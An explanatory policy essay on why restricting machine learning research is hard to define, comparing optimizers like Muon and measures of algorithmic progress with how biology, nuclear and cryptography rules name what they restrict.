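# Why Restricted Machine Learning Research Is Hard to Define

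## What a rule restricting research has to specify

In machine learning, programs acquire their abilities from data instead of from instructions that a person writes. Some of these programs can now help an attacker break into a computer network. People who work on AI policy have for some years discussed whether the law should restrict parts of machine learning research, or its publication, as it restricts work on dangerous pathogens. Whoever drafts such a law has to describe the work it covers.

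In biology, a rule can describe what it restricts very briefly. The United States regulation on dangerous germs and poisons, published online in the eCFR, lists *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, as item 36 of *Select Agents and Toxins*. Under the eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a certificate of registration, apart from some exemptions. The regulation does not cover dead bacteria, so a laboratory may have to check whether its culture is alive. It can identify the bacterium and make that check without predicting what anyone will do with it.

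Someone who invents a faster way to train AI models has no such test to run. Jordan, Jin and colleagues introduced *Muon* (2024), an optimizer, which is the part of a training program that decides how to adjust a model after each batch of examples. They offered it as a replacement for AdamW, the usual optimizer, and claimed over 30% better sample efficiency, meaning that a model needs less data to learn as much. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a family of open Portuguese language models whose developers adopted Muon after a small pilot run. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-V4. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, later gave a version of that model a set of hacking exercises. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that it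 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. Jordan and colleagues might have guessed in 2024 that Muon would be used both in models like Tucano and in models with strong hacking skills, but they could not have learned from any experiment on Muon itself whether they were contributing to a harm.

### What researchers publish

A typical paper in the field proposes a method and reports experiments on it. For example, the experiments in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compared two training algorithms, Muon and AdamW, on two kinds of data and on models of five sizes, from 100 million to 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) to reach the same error.

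Authors often publish their code along with a paper, and sometimes the trained model. Guidance from Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings companies and research groups together on responsible AI practice, splits a project into research insights, data, the model, the code, and an interface through which outsiders can use the model. A researcher can release each of these separately, in full or in part. The form of the code also matters, because a program that trains a model on one GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computation) is much less useful to a malicious actor than one that spreads the training over hundreds. In one of the guidance's cautionary scenarios, a student rebuilds a withheld system from the parts its makers published. A draft law that restricts "publication" therefore has to state which of these things it means.

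### How a developer trains a model

A language model is a very large formula that takes text as input and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. It contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called **weights** or parameters, which start out random, so its first predictions are useless. Training repeats one cycle many times. The developer's program runs text through the model, compares the predictions with the tokens that follow, and computes the error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates how a small increase in each weight would change the loss. Together, these values are the gradient. The optimizer uses the gradient to adjust each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle starts again with new text.

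Nobody has to set a task in this procedure, because the right answers are already in the text. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, treat this self-supervision as the most distinctive feature of general-purpose AI, because a model that learns to fill in missing words builds an internal representation it can use on tasks it was not trained for. Developers usually follow this pre-training with shorter rounds of fine-tuning, which adjust the existing weights for particular behaviour. Someone else can also fine-tune the model later without knowing how it was built or telling the original developer.

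The optimizer has a small, precisely defined role. In its simplest form, the update is W ← W − ηG, where W is the table of weights in one layer of the model, G is its gradient and η is a small step size. AdamW refines this by choosing a separate step size for each weight from the recent history of its gradient. Muon works on the whole table at once. It keeps a running average of gradients, M, which can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists how strongly the update pushes in each of its independent directions. Muon then replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which sets all those strengths to one, so the weights move as far in the weak directions as in the strong ones. It computes this with the Newton–Schulz iteration, a few rounds of matrix multiplication that take less computation than finding U, Σ and V. The procedure uses only weights, gradients and settings, so it is the same whether the training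 text is Portuguese news or software manuals.

Engineers measure the size of a training run by its **training compute**, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese model, gives enough detail to estimate this number. The model has a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time, and its pre-training used 15.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per token, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. **Scaling** means enlarging the model, the data and the compute together, which improves predictions fairly steadily. Kimi K2's successor, described in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion weights.

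A better optimizer is a partial substitute for compute. Pre-training takes millions of GPU hours, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), so even a modest gain frees a lot of compute, which a developer can use to train a larger model. Estimates of the gain from Muon vary. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* cites a result that Muon gets twice as much out of a given amount of compute as AdamW, which is well above the 10–15% saving in tokens. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon won all 20 paired comparisons when both optimizers trained on the same amount of data. But AdamW was faster on language models in measured training time, because the standard Muon code spent over half of that time on the optimizer's own arithmetic. Those models were small, and the ranking may differ in large runs. Two years after Muon's invention, researchers still disagree about how much faster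 it is, and its speed is far easier to measure than its contribution to harm.

A trained model is stored as a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and gives customers access through an interface. **Open release** means publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. According to AISI, this lets users keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks, and rely on a version that no provider can withdraw, and it allows some safety research that needs access to the weights. But the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or recall the model, and people who have the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model decline harmful requests. AISI describes the resulting risk, for a model with dangerous abilities, as persistent and irreversible.

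### Method, model, application

A restriction on research can take hold at three layers, and Muon's history runs through all of them.

The **method** is a general way of building or training models, here the optimizer Muon. A rule at this layer would cover the paper and code that describe it. The rule would apply earliest, before any dangerous model exists, but also where the link to harm is weakest. Wang and colleagues compare the makers of general-purpose models with telephone makers, who are not legally liable for crimes that people organise over the phone. The inventor of an optimizer is a step further removed from the harm, more like someone who has found a cheaper way to make telephones.

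The **model** is one particular set of weights, such as DeepSeek-V4. This gives a rule a definite object, since an official can ask who trained the model, how much compute the training took and whether the weights are public, and can run tests on it. However, Wang and colleagues argue that the same model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants, and that these uses share only technical properties such as compute and size. These properties are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm. Wang and colleagues would still accept such proxies as a last resort, for severe and plausible risks that rules on use cannot practically reach.

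The **application** is what someone does with the model, or a piece of work that serves one identifiable use. One example is asking a model for an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software to make it do what an attacker wants. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, among the models pre-trained with Muon. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, a later release in the series, and found that its safeguards allow help with exploit development. ExploitBench, a set of tests from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well models do this work, using 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code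 execution, the stage that lets an attacker take over the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

A rule at the application layer can name something specific, a working exploit for a known flaw in a known program, and Wang and colleagues think regulation should generally aim at this layer. But by that stage different people have already published the optimizer and the weights, and a rule against asking for exploits binds only people who are willing to obey it or whom the police can find. A rule at the method layer would come in time, but it would have to cover Tucano along with everything else.

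### Binding and voluntary norms

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI misuse, separates "soft norms" such as review before publication from "hard laws" such as export controls. How precise a rule's wording has to be depends heavily on which kind it is. The report also suggests cryptography as the nearest precedent for AI, since both consist of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and have a very wide range of legitimate uses.

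A **binding norm** is a rule with consequences for breaking it, such as a fine or the loss of a licence. It needs a **trigger category**, which is a description of the work it covers. In rules on plague research, the trigger category is the name of the organism. The duty to register, the inspections and the penalties all depend on this description, and if it is wrong, careful enforcement only makes matters worse.

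When a rule carries penalties, the category of research that triggers it should pass five tests. Researchers must be able to know in advance whether the category covers their work; Wang and colleagues call foreseeability a bedrock limit on legal liability. The category should include the work that matters and exclude the work that does not. Compute thresholds can fail both tests, missing a misinformation bot that needs little compute and covering a climate model. The category should also remain effective when techniques change. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, and seed producers responded by inducing random mutations with chemicals or radiation. This gave them commercially useful modified crops that the law did not cover and that were possibly riskier. Finally, someone other than the researcher, such as an inspector or a judge, must be able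 to check whether the work is covered.

Voluntary norms avoid most of these problems. Partnership on AI's guidance consists largely of questions for researchers to ask themselves, such as "Is it foundational research, or could it be directly applied or productized?" and how a science fiction author would turn the work into a dystopian story. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) proposes rating research from low to high on how much harm it could do, how soon the harm might come, how easily people could get the knowledge and how much skill they would need. These are sensible things to think about, and a researcher who answers them badly loses little. If they were used to define an offence, the same vagueness would do damage. Two honest officials could rate Muon differently, and a cautious student would drop harmless work to be safe.

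Laws often use vague terms such as "reasonable care", which courts apply every day. Lawyers call such a test a standard, because a judge applies it to the facts, whereas a rule fixes the line in advance. A law on AI could also use a standard. California's legislature passed one in S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have made developers assess whether a model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm". But a standard needs some shared sense of what reasonable people do, which drivers and surgeons have built up over many accidents. Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can make the S.B. 1047 assessment properly from the model alone, without knowing how people will use it. Someone assessing an optimizer would have even less information.

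Another option is to leave research unrestricted and punish misuse. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in language technology, reports that argument from earlier work, along with the view that any limits on publishing should come from the research community itself. Punishing misuse is surely the right approach much of the time. It is weakest where the misuser is anonymous or abroad and the weights are already public, which is the case that makes people want to restrict research. Their proposal depends on whether any trigger category, defined by method, model or application, can cover the dangerous work without covering the whole field.

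## How biology, nuclear and cryptography rules name what they restrict

U.S. lawmakers and officials have also had to define what to restrict in three older fields. Their rules name organisms in biology, a subject in nuclear physics and a function in cryptography, and each approach has caused different problems.

### Biology: from named germs to feared outcomes

The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the US health and agriculture departments, maintains a list of restricted biological agents and toxins that includes plague. It traces its history to the 1995 arrest of an Ohio microbiologist who had lied to a culture collection to get plague bacteria by mail. He was convicted of fraud because no law prohibited possessing the bacteria. In 1996 Congress ordered the government to draw up the list, and after the 2001 anthrax letters it made unregistered possession a crime.

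The list now has 63 entries, down from 67 in 2020, and 230 organisations were registered in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Officials must review it at least every two years. In January 2024, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) proposed dropping three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people catch from livestock, and moving Nipah virus into the tier with the strictest rules (Federal Register, 2024). The CDC finalised its updates that December in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024).

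Naming organisms is a good way to decide who may keep them, but it is less useful for deciding which research is dangerous. In 2011, two groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The alarm was about the alteration, which a list of organisms cannot describe.

In 2012 the US government issued a policy on **dual-use research of concern**, meaning life-science research that someone could directly misapply to do serious harm. It applied to federally funded work that both used one of 15 agents, including plague, Ebola and smallpox, and fell under one of seven kinds of experiment: making the agent more harmful, defeating immunity or vaccines, conferring resistance to drugs or evading detection, making the agent spread more easily, changing which hosts it infects, making hosts more susceptible, or re-creating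 an extinct or eradicated agent. Either condition alone would have been far too broad, because the list of agents would have covered routine diagnostic work and the list of experiments would have covered much of microbiology. A second policy in 2014 added duties for universities and other institutions.

Few projects met both of the policy's conditions, and they were not obviously the right ones to restrict. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) reports that several experts called the policy both too broad and too narrow. It could cover projects that worried nobody and miss worrying ones that met neither condition. Michael Imperiale, of the University of Michigan, asked about gene drives, which push a genetic change through a wild population, and about technologies that nobody had thought of yet. He also doubted that journal editors and reviewers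 had the training to spot dangerous papers. Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the same inquiry that the journal had sought technical assessments of six papers in 2015 and 2016 and had rejected none because of risk.

The synthesis of horsepox is the usual example of a project that a list of agents misses. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that may no longer exist in nature, and doctors do not regard it as a serious danger to people. A team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta assembled the virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier, and published the work in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018. Tonix, an American drug company, funded the work in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that the paper made it easier to re-create smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980.

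Neither the select agent list nor the 15 agents of the 2012 policy included horsepox. One of the seven experiments was the re-creation of an extinct or eradicated agent, but it counted only if the agent was one of the 15. Smallpox was on the list, and horsepox, the obvious rehearsal for it, was not. (The policy would not have applied anyway, because the work took place in Canada with private money.)

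The list has a reasonable defence. Horsepox is not very dangerous, so the list was right about the organism. Researchers had also built poliovirus from ordered DNA in 2002, so the principle was already known, and *PLOS ONE*'s committee on dual-use research cleared the paper. The dispute was about how much the paper taught other people about building a virus much larger than poliovirus. An agent list cannot settle that dispute, because it does not describe knowledge.

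A new policy in May 2024 enlarged both lists. It covered all the select agents and some other high-risk pathogens, raised the number of experimental outcomes to nine, and added a category for work that might give a pathogen the ability to cause a pandemic. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order's list of covered activities resembles the experiments in the earlier policies.

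The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It drops the list of agents but still restricts research by type of experiment. It bars federal funding for work with a biological agent if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The agent can be any microorganism able to cause harm. The seven outcomes closely match those of 2012, and Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, finds that most of them were already in a 2004 advisory report. The outcome about extinct agents no longer depends on a list, so it could now cover a horsepox project if the project were federally funded and officials thought the consequences could be serious.

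The wider coverage makes the boundary harder to see. Drug developers routinely grow bacteria in the presence of an antibiotic to study how resistance arises. Read literally, one of the seven outcomes covers this. Whether the ban applies then depends on the "consequences", which the policy defines as ranging from a surge in hospital admissions to trade losses in agriculture. Work that only *might* produce one of the outcomes counts as "potential" gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after review by an independent body. Experts have to judge whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood", and they could disagree in good faith. Purely computational work, such as designing an organism in software, is outside the ban unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved.

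The lead scientist must attest in writing whether a project falls under the definition. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous work that arises unexpectedly can lose current funding and up to five years' eligibility for more. Each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project falls outside the definition, but an auditor must make the same judgement as the scientist with less knowledge of the project. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) points out that institutions must now assess all their life-science research, including work that nobody had thought risky. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that the restrictions could weaken preparation for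 outbreaks.

As of mid-November 2026, the July policy has replaced its predecessors of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 and left the select agent rules and export controls unchanged. Funding agencies still have to write instructions for applying it, and the policy sets their deadline at 120 days in one section and 180 in another. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay on hold until its own requirements were ready. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still shows them on hold.

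The Harvard list also includes a very different kind of rule. Starting in July 2027, NIH guidance of 13 November will require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. The rule applies to ordering DNA, a step the horsepox team could not avoid. An inspector can check compliance from purchase records without judging what the research might lead to.

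### Nuclear weapons: a subject that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secret information called **Restricted Data**. According to the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), the category covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The Act excludes only data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

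New information about nuclear weapon design is Restricted Data, which is secret as soon as it exists and stays secret until a reviewer releases it. Most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, and the classification usually expires on a set date. According to the encyclopedia article *Restricted Data*, people have read "all data" in the definition to include information that no government agency created. This is why Restricted Data is called "born secret" or "born classified".

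Read literally, the definition covers an undergraduate textbook on nuclear power, since power reactors use enriched uranium to produce energy. The Act restricts nearly everything at first and relies on officials to remove whatever is harmless, and the government has declassified most information about civilian reactors. In 1954 Congress also moved information about the military use of weapons into a separate category with easier access, because soldiers who only stored or handled weapons had needed the same slow security clearance as the people who designed them.

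Nuclear rules name what they restrict through classification guides, which list the facts that are secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data Information*, in a version that predates 2018, someone with access to nuclear secrets who believes that a piece of information may be Restricted Data submits it to a trained classifier, who looks for the relevant entry in a guide. If no guide covers it, the classifier sends it to the Department of Energy's director of declassification, who has 90 days to decide. Many of the guides are themselves secret, so outsiders cannot consult them.

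The department's booklet for reviewers has a long list of key words, sites and names that often occur in nuclear documents. The list is meant to get the right documents to a trained reviewer. It cannot settle whether a document is secret, and the introduction warns that the booklet "will not help you determine what is and what isn't classified". A list of words such as "optimizer" or "scaling" could likewise only direct machine learning documents to a reviewer, and somebody would still have to write the guide.

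The "born secret" reading, which seems to classify information without any decision, is most awkward when a private person works out something sensitive without government help. Under the 2013 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, such information became classified only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy personally decided so in writing, and the department had to publish a notice. The department used this power in 2001 for parts of SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed. A 1979 court case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb ended before the courts had settled how far the Act can reach. The Department of Energy revised the regulations in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), and the online Code of Federal Regulations shows further changes in July 2026, so anyone who wants to copy the procedure should start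 from the current text.

Defining restricted nuclear information by subject has worked for eighty years. Weapon design has almost no civilian use, the people who work on it are mostly government employees and contractors with clearances, and a would-be bomb maker also needs material that is very hard to produce. Under those conditions, a law can be extremely broad without disturbing much ordinary science. Machine learning meets none of these conditions. A law covering "all data concerning" the training of powerful models would take in Muon, most of the field's textbooks and thousands of new papers a month, and officials would have to clear each harmless item before anybody could use it.

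### Cryptography: a function that everyone came to need

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* treats cryptography as the closest precedent for AI. Until 1996, the United States controlled exports of cryptographic devices and software as weapons. They were on the munitions list, the State Department's catalogue of arms that need an export licence, along with tanks and missiles. The list defined cryptographic products by their function, the ability to keep information secret.

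This description was fairly precise. A program needed a licence if it used a cipher to hide a message, but not if it used the same cipher only to prove that nobody had altered the message. The encryption in cash machines didn't need a licence either. Engineers could usually tell whether a product needed one, and an official could check by running it.

Researchers had a harder time with the export rules on cryptography. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, wrote to the engineering society IEEE that speakers at an upcoming conference might violate the rules by presenting their papers. The agency said he had acted on his own, but university lawyers took the letter seriously. A committee of academics and officials later recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, and some did. As late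 as 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export a book of cryptographic source code freely but would need a licence for a floppy disk containing the same code.

To let ordinary software through, officials considered key length as well as function. From 1992 they readily approved mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so trying every 40-bit key takes 2⁴⁰ attempts, or about 1.1 trillion. Each further bit doubles the work. A 56-bit key, the length in the federal standard of the time, takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many attempts.

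The key-length limit was easy to state and check, but it was out of date within a few years. In 1995 a French researcher broke the 40-bit encryption in the export version of the Netscape web browser in about eight days, using spare computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. These attacks gave buyers a good reason to avoid products that met the export limit.

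The government gave way in stages:

- In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain the keys.
- In 1998 the Commerce Department dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger ones for banks, insurers, health services and online merchants in many countries.
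- In January 2000 it allowed retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few embargoed countries. Anyone who put encryption source code on the internet only had to notify the government.

By then web browsers routinely encrypted credit card numbers, and foreign programmers had strong ciphers of their own. The ability to keep information secret, which had once distinguished military and diplomatic equipment, was now part of buying a book online. Police and intelligence agencies still had reasons to worry about encryption, but the description, though still accurate, no longer separated the users they worried about from everyone else.

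The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products abroad for several years, and an intelligence agency might consider that worth the lost sales. Someone drafting a rule on machine learning might also settle for a delay. But a cipher has a recognisable function, which gave the encryption rule an advantage that a rule on optimizers would lack. The optimizer Muon trains a model with less data or compute, and that description would have fit a harmless product from the first day.

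### The five tests

These failures make the five tests for a trigger category more exact. A rule's coverage is foreseeable only if authors can tell whether it includes their work without asking an official. A laboratory that works with plague can do this. A physicist without clearance can tell that a subject is weapon design but cannot read the guide that settles the details.

A rule that catches more dangerous work tends to cover more harmless work too, and when dangerous work is rare, even a small error rate on harmless work becomes a serious problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one paper in a thousand is dangerous, and that a rule catches 90% of the dangerous papers and wrongly covers 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 papers, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and also cover 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the papers it covered would be dangerous.

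The select agent list has lasted because officials keep revising it. The 40-bit limit on encryption keys failed because computers became faster. Restricting encryption by its function, secrecy, failed because people began to need it for online shopping, and a different key-length limit would not have prevented that.

Whether an outsider can check a category depends on what evidence they can get. They can grow a culture or measure the length of a key, but asking a second expert to estimate "societal consequences" is only a partial check.

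| Test | Biology: select agent list | Biology: 2026 outcomes | Nuclear: subject | Cryptography: secrecy function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | Yes | Partly; experts can disagree about consequences | Partly; many guides are secret | Yes for products, no for papers |
| Catches what matters | Partly; missed horsepox | Better, but only with federal money | Mostly; doubtful for private work | Partly; foreign ciphers were out of reach |
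| Spares what does not | Partly; includes routine work on listed germs | Poorly, unless reviewers read it narrowly | Only through declassification | No, once commerce depended on it |
| Lasts | Yes, with regular revision | Too early to tell | Yes, for eighty years | No |
| Can be checked | Yes, by a laboratory test | Partly; an auditor repeats the judgement | Yes, but only by cleared reviewers | Yes, by running the program |

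Some of these failures have damaged the rules more than others. The select agent list has missed things for decades but remains in force, because few people need a licence to keep plague and officials can add an entry when they discover a gap. Encryption controls burdened a growing industry and its customers, who had the money and the motive to fight them. A restriction on general machine learning methods would affect a much larger industry than the one that beat the encryption controls, so the rule would have to spare harmless work to survive as well as to be fair.

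## What a single machine learning advance contributes to harm

A rule against publishing general methods would burden a lot of harmless work, so it would be justified only if the papers it stopped contributed noticeably to harm. Some papers have changed the field far more than others, as five well-known examples show.

### Five method papers

Kingma and Ba's *Adam* (2014) introduced the optimizer from which AdamW descends. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square. This lets a weight move a useful distance even if its gradient is always small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models with and without certain innovations and compared how much compute each version needed to reach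 the same loss, a ratio they call the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means that the older method needs twice the compute. Adam's gain over plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for every weight, was below 2 and did not seem to grow with scale. They also cite work in which carefully tuned gradient descent nearly matched Adam. Much of Adam's value probably comes from sparing people that tuning, which helps almost everyone who trains a neural network, including students.

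*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer as a better way to translate between languages. The leading language models of the time, LSTMs, read a text one word at a time and carried a memory forward. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, which suits GPUs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the transformer improved language models as much as using about 7 times the compute would have, with a 95% interval from 3 to 46. Gundlach and colleagues found that this gain depends on how good a model the developer wants. It was about 8 times at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one, and they estimate 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. The transformer has helped everyone, but developers with the most compute have gained by far the most.

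*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, showed that a language model's loss falls smoothly as training compute C grows, roughly as C^−0.05. It introduced no new training method. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by only about 3.4%, but because the improvement is predictable, a company could estimate what a very large run would achieve before paying for it. The paper's advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more data was wrong, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with the "Chinchilla" scaling law. Ho and colleagues calculate that this correction saves a factor of 2 to 4 in compute at the largest scales. Few people outside large companies could act on either result.

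Dao and colleagues' *FlashAttention* (2022) reorders the transformer's central calculation, without changing the result, so that the GPU moves less data between its large, slow memory and its small, fast one. They trained a standard language model 15% faster than the record at the time, and the gains are larger for long texts. Because the method saves time but not arithmetic, a measure based on FLOP shows no improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that work of this kind mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable.

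*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards good answers. The usual method also trains a second model to predict how well the first should do. GRPO instead has the model answer each question several times and scores each answer against the group's average, so it needs no second model and uses less memory. In the paper's experiments, it raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek then used GRPO to train R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and released the weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute, though they cost more to run. GRPO is one part of that change, and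 it is especially useful to teams with few GPUs that start from another developer's open-weight model.

### From Adam to a theft

In 2019 thieves took about €220,000 from a British energy company by telephoning its chief executive in what sounded like the voice of his boss in Germany. The company's insurer believed they had used AI to imitate the voice. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use the case to show why some misuse of AI is hard to guard against. The case also shows how far removed a general method can be from a harm it contributes to.

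The Adam optimiser came out in 2014. Three years later, Google researchers used it to train Tacotron 2, a system that turns text into natural speech. They also needed a network design, GPUs and about 25 hours of recordings by a professional speaker. Other researchers worked out how to copy a particular voice from a short sample, and somebody made such a tool available. The thieves who used a cloned voice to impersonate a company's boss then needed recordings of the boss, the name of a person who could authorise payments, a plausible story about an urgent supplier and bank accounts to move the money through. The company also allowed transfers to be authorised by a phone call.

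Nobody has publicly identified the thieves' software, so even with hindsight the link to Adam is only likely. The link is also weak, because an earlier optimizer, RMSProp, already used the running average of squared gradients. If speech researchers had been forced to rely on RMSProp, or to use twice the compute, they would probably have had working systems at about the same time. Researchers who worked on copying a voice from a short sample could have foreseen impersonation, and their work is much more closely connected to the crime. Kingma and Ba could have foreseen only that people would train many kinds of network.

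### How fast training gets cheaper

A single optimizer changes little, but many improvements together have greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. This reduction over time is called **algorithmic progress**.

Ho and colleagues collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The two fractions shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make a model behave as if N and D were larger, by factors that grow exponentially over time, and they fitted those growth rates to the data. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. They found that the compute needed for a given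 performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7× a year.

A serious weakness of this method is that it assumes every laboratory has equally good software at any one time. Epoch AI reports an objection by the economist Parker Whitfill that this assumption could distort the estimate, perhaps overstating the rate ninefold. Ho and colleagues also note that their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, although their data do not directly show a gap of that size.

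Other researchers have measured different things. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mainly uses the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common capability scale and includes an estimate for the most compute-efficient ones. A forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, looks at how quickly the compute needed to match another developer's existing capability falls. A commenter thought 60 was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks.

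| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated to large scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Depends on scale |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Tadepalli | Running open-weight models | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with the best algorithms | 9× | 3–40× |
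| Epoch AI | All training, one researcher's best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Matching a known capability | 60× | Not given |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2–6× a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of around 3–4×. Those three agree less than they appear to, because one concerns the cost of running models and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Some of the high figures also include **distillation**, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation makes it cheaper to catch up with the larger model but does not show how to build a better one.

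The difference between these estimates matters a great deal for misuse. The Kimi K2 run described earlier took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed to train an equally good model halves each year, it would be about 2 × 10²³ FLOP after four years. If it falls tenfold each year, it would be 3 × 10²⁰. One modern GPU sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 15 years for the larger run and nine days for the smaller. Epoch AI raises the worry that if software improves quickly enough, novices may soon be able to train models of their own that could help them make biological weapons. The same uncertainty affects any rule that uses a fixed compute threshold.

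### Where the gains come from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain. They tested the usual components of a language model one at a time, including optimizers, normalization (which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range) and ways of encoding each word's position. Most gave well under a twofold gain. Multiplied together, the separate gains over an LSTM came to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the changes gained only 7.9-fold, because improvements often overlap. Even with other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and models that activate only part of their weights at a time, the total for small models was about 76-fold.

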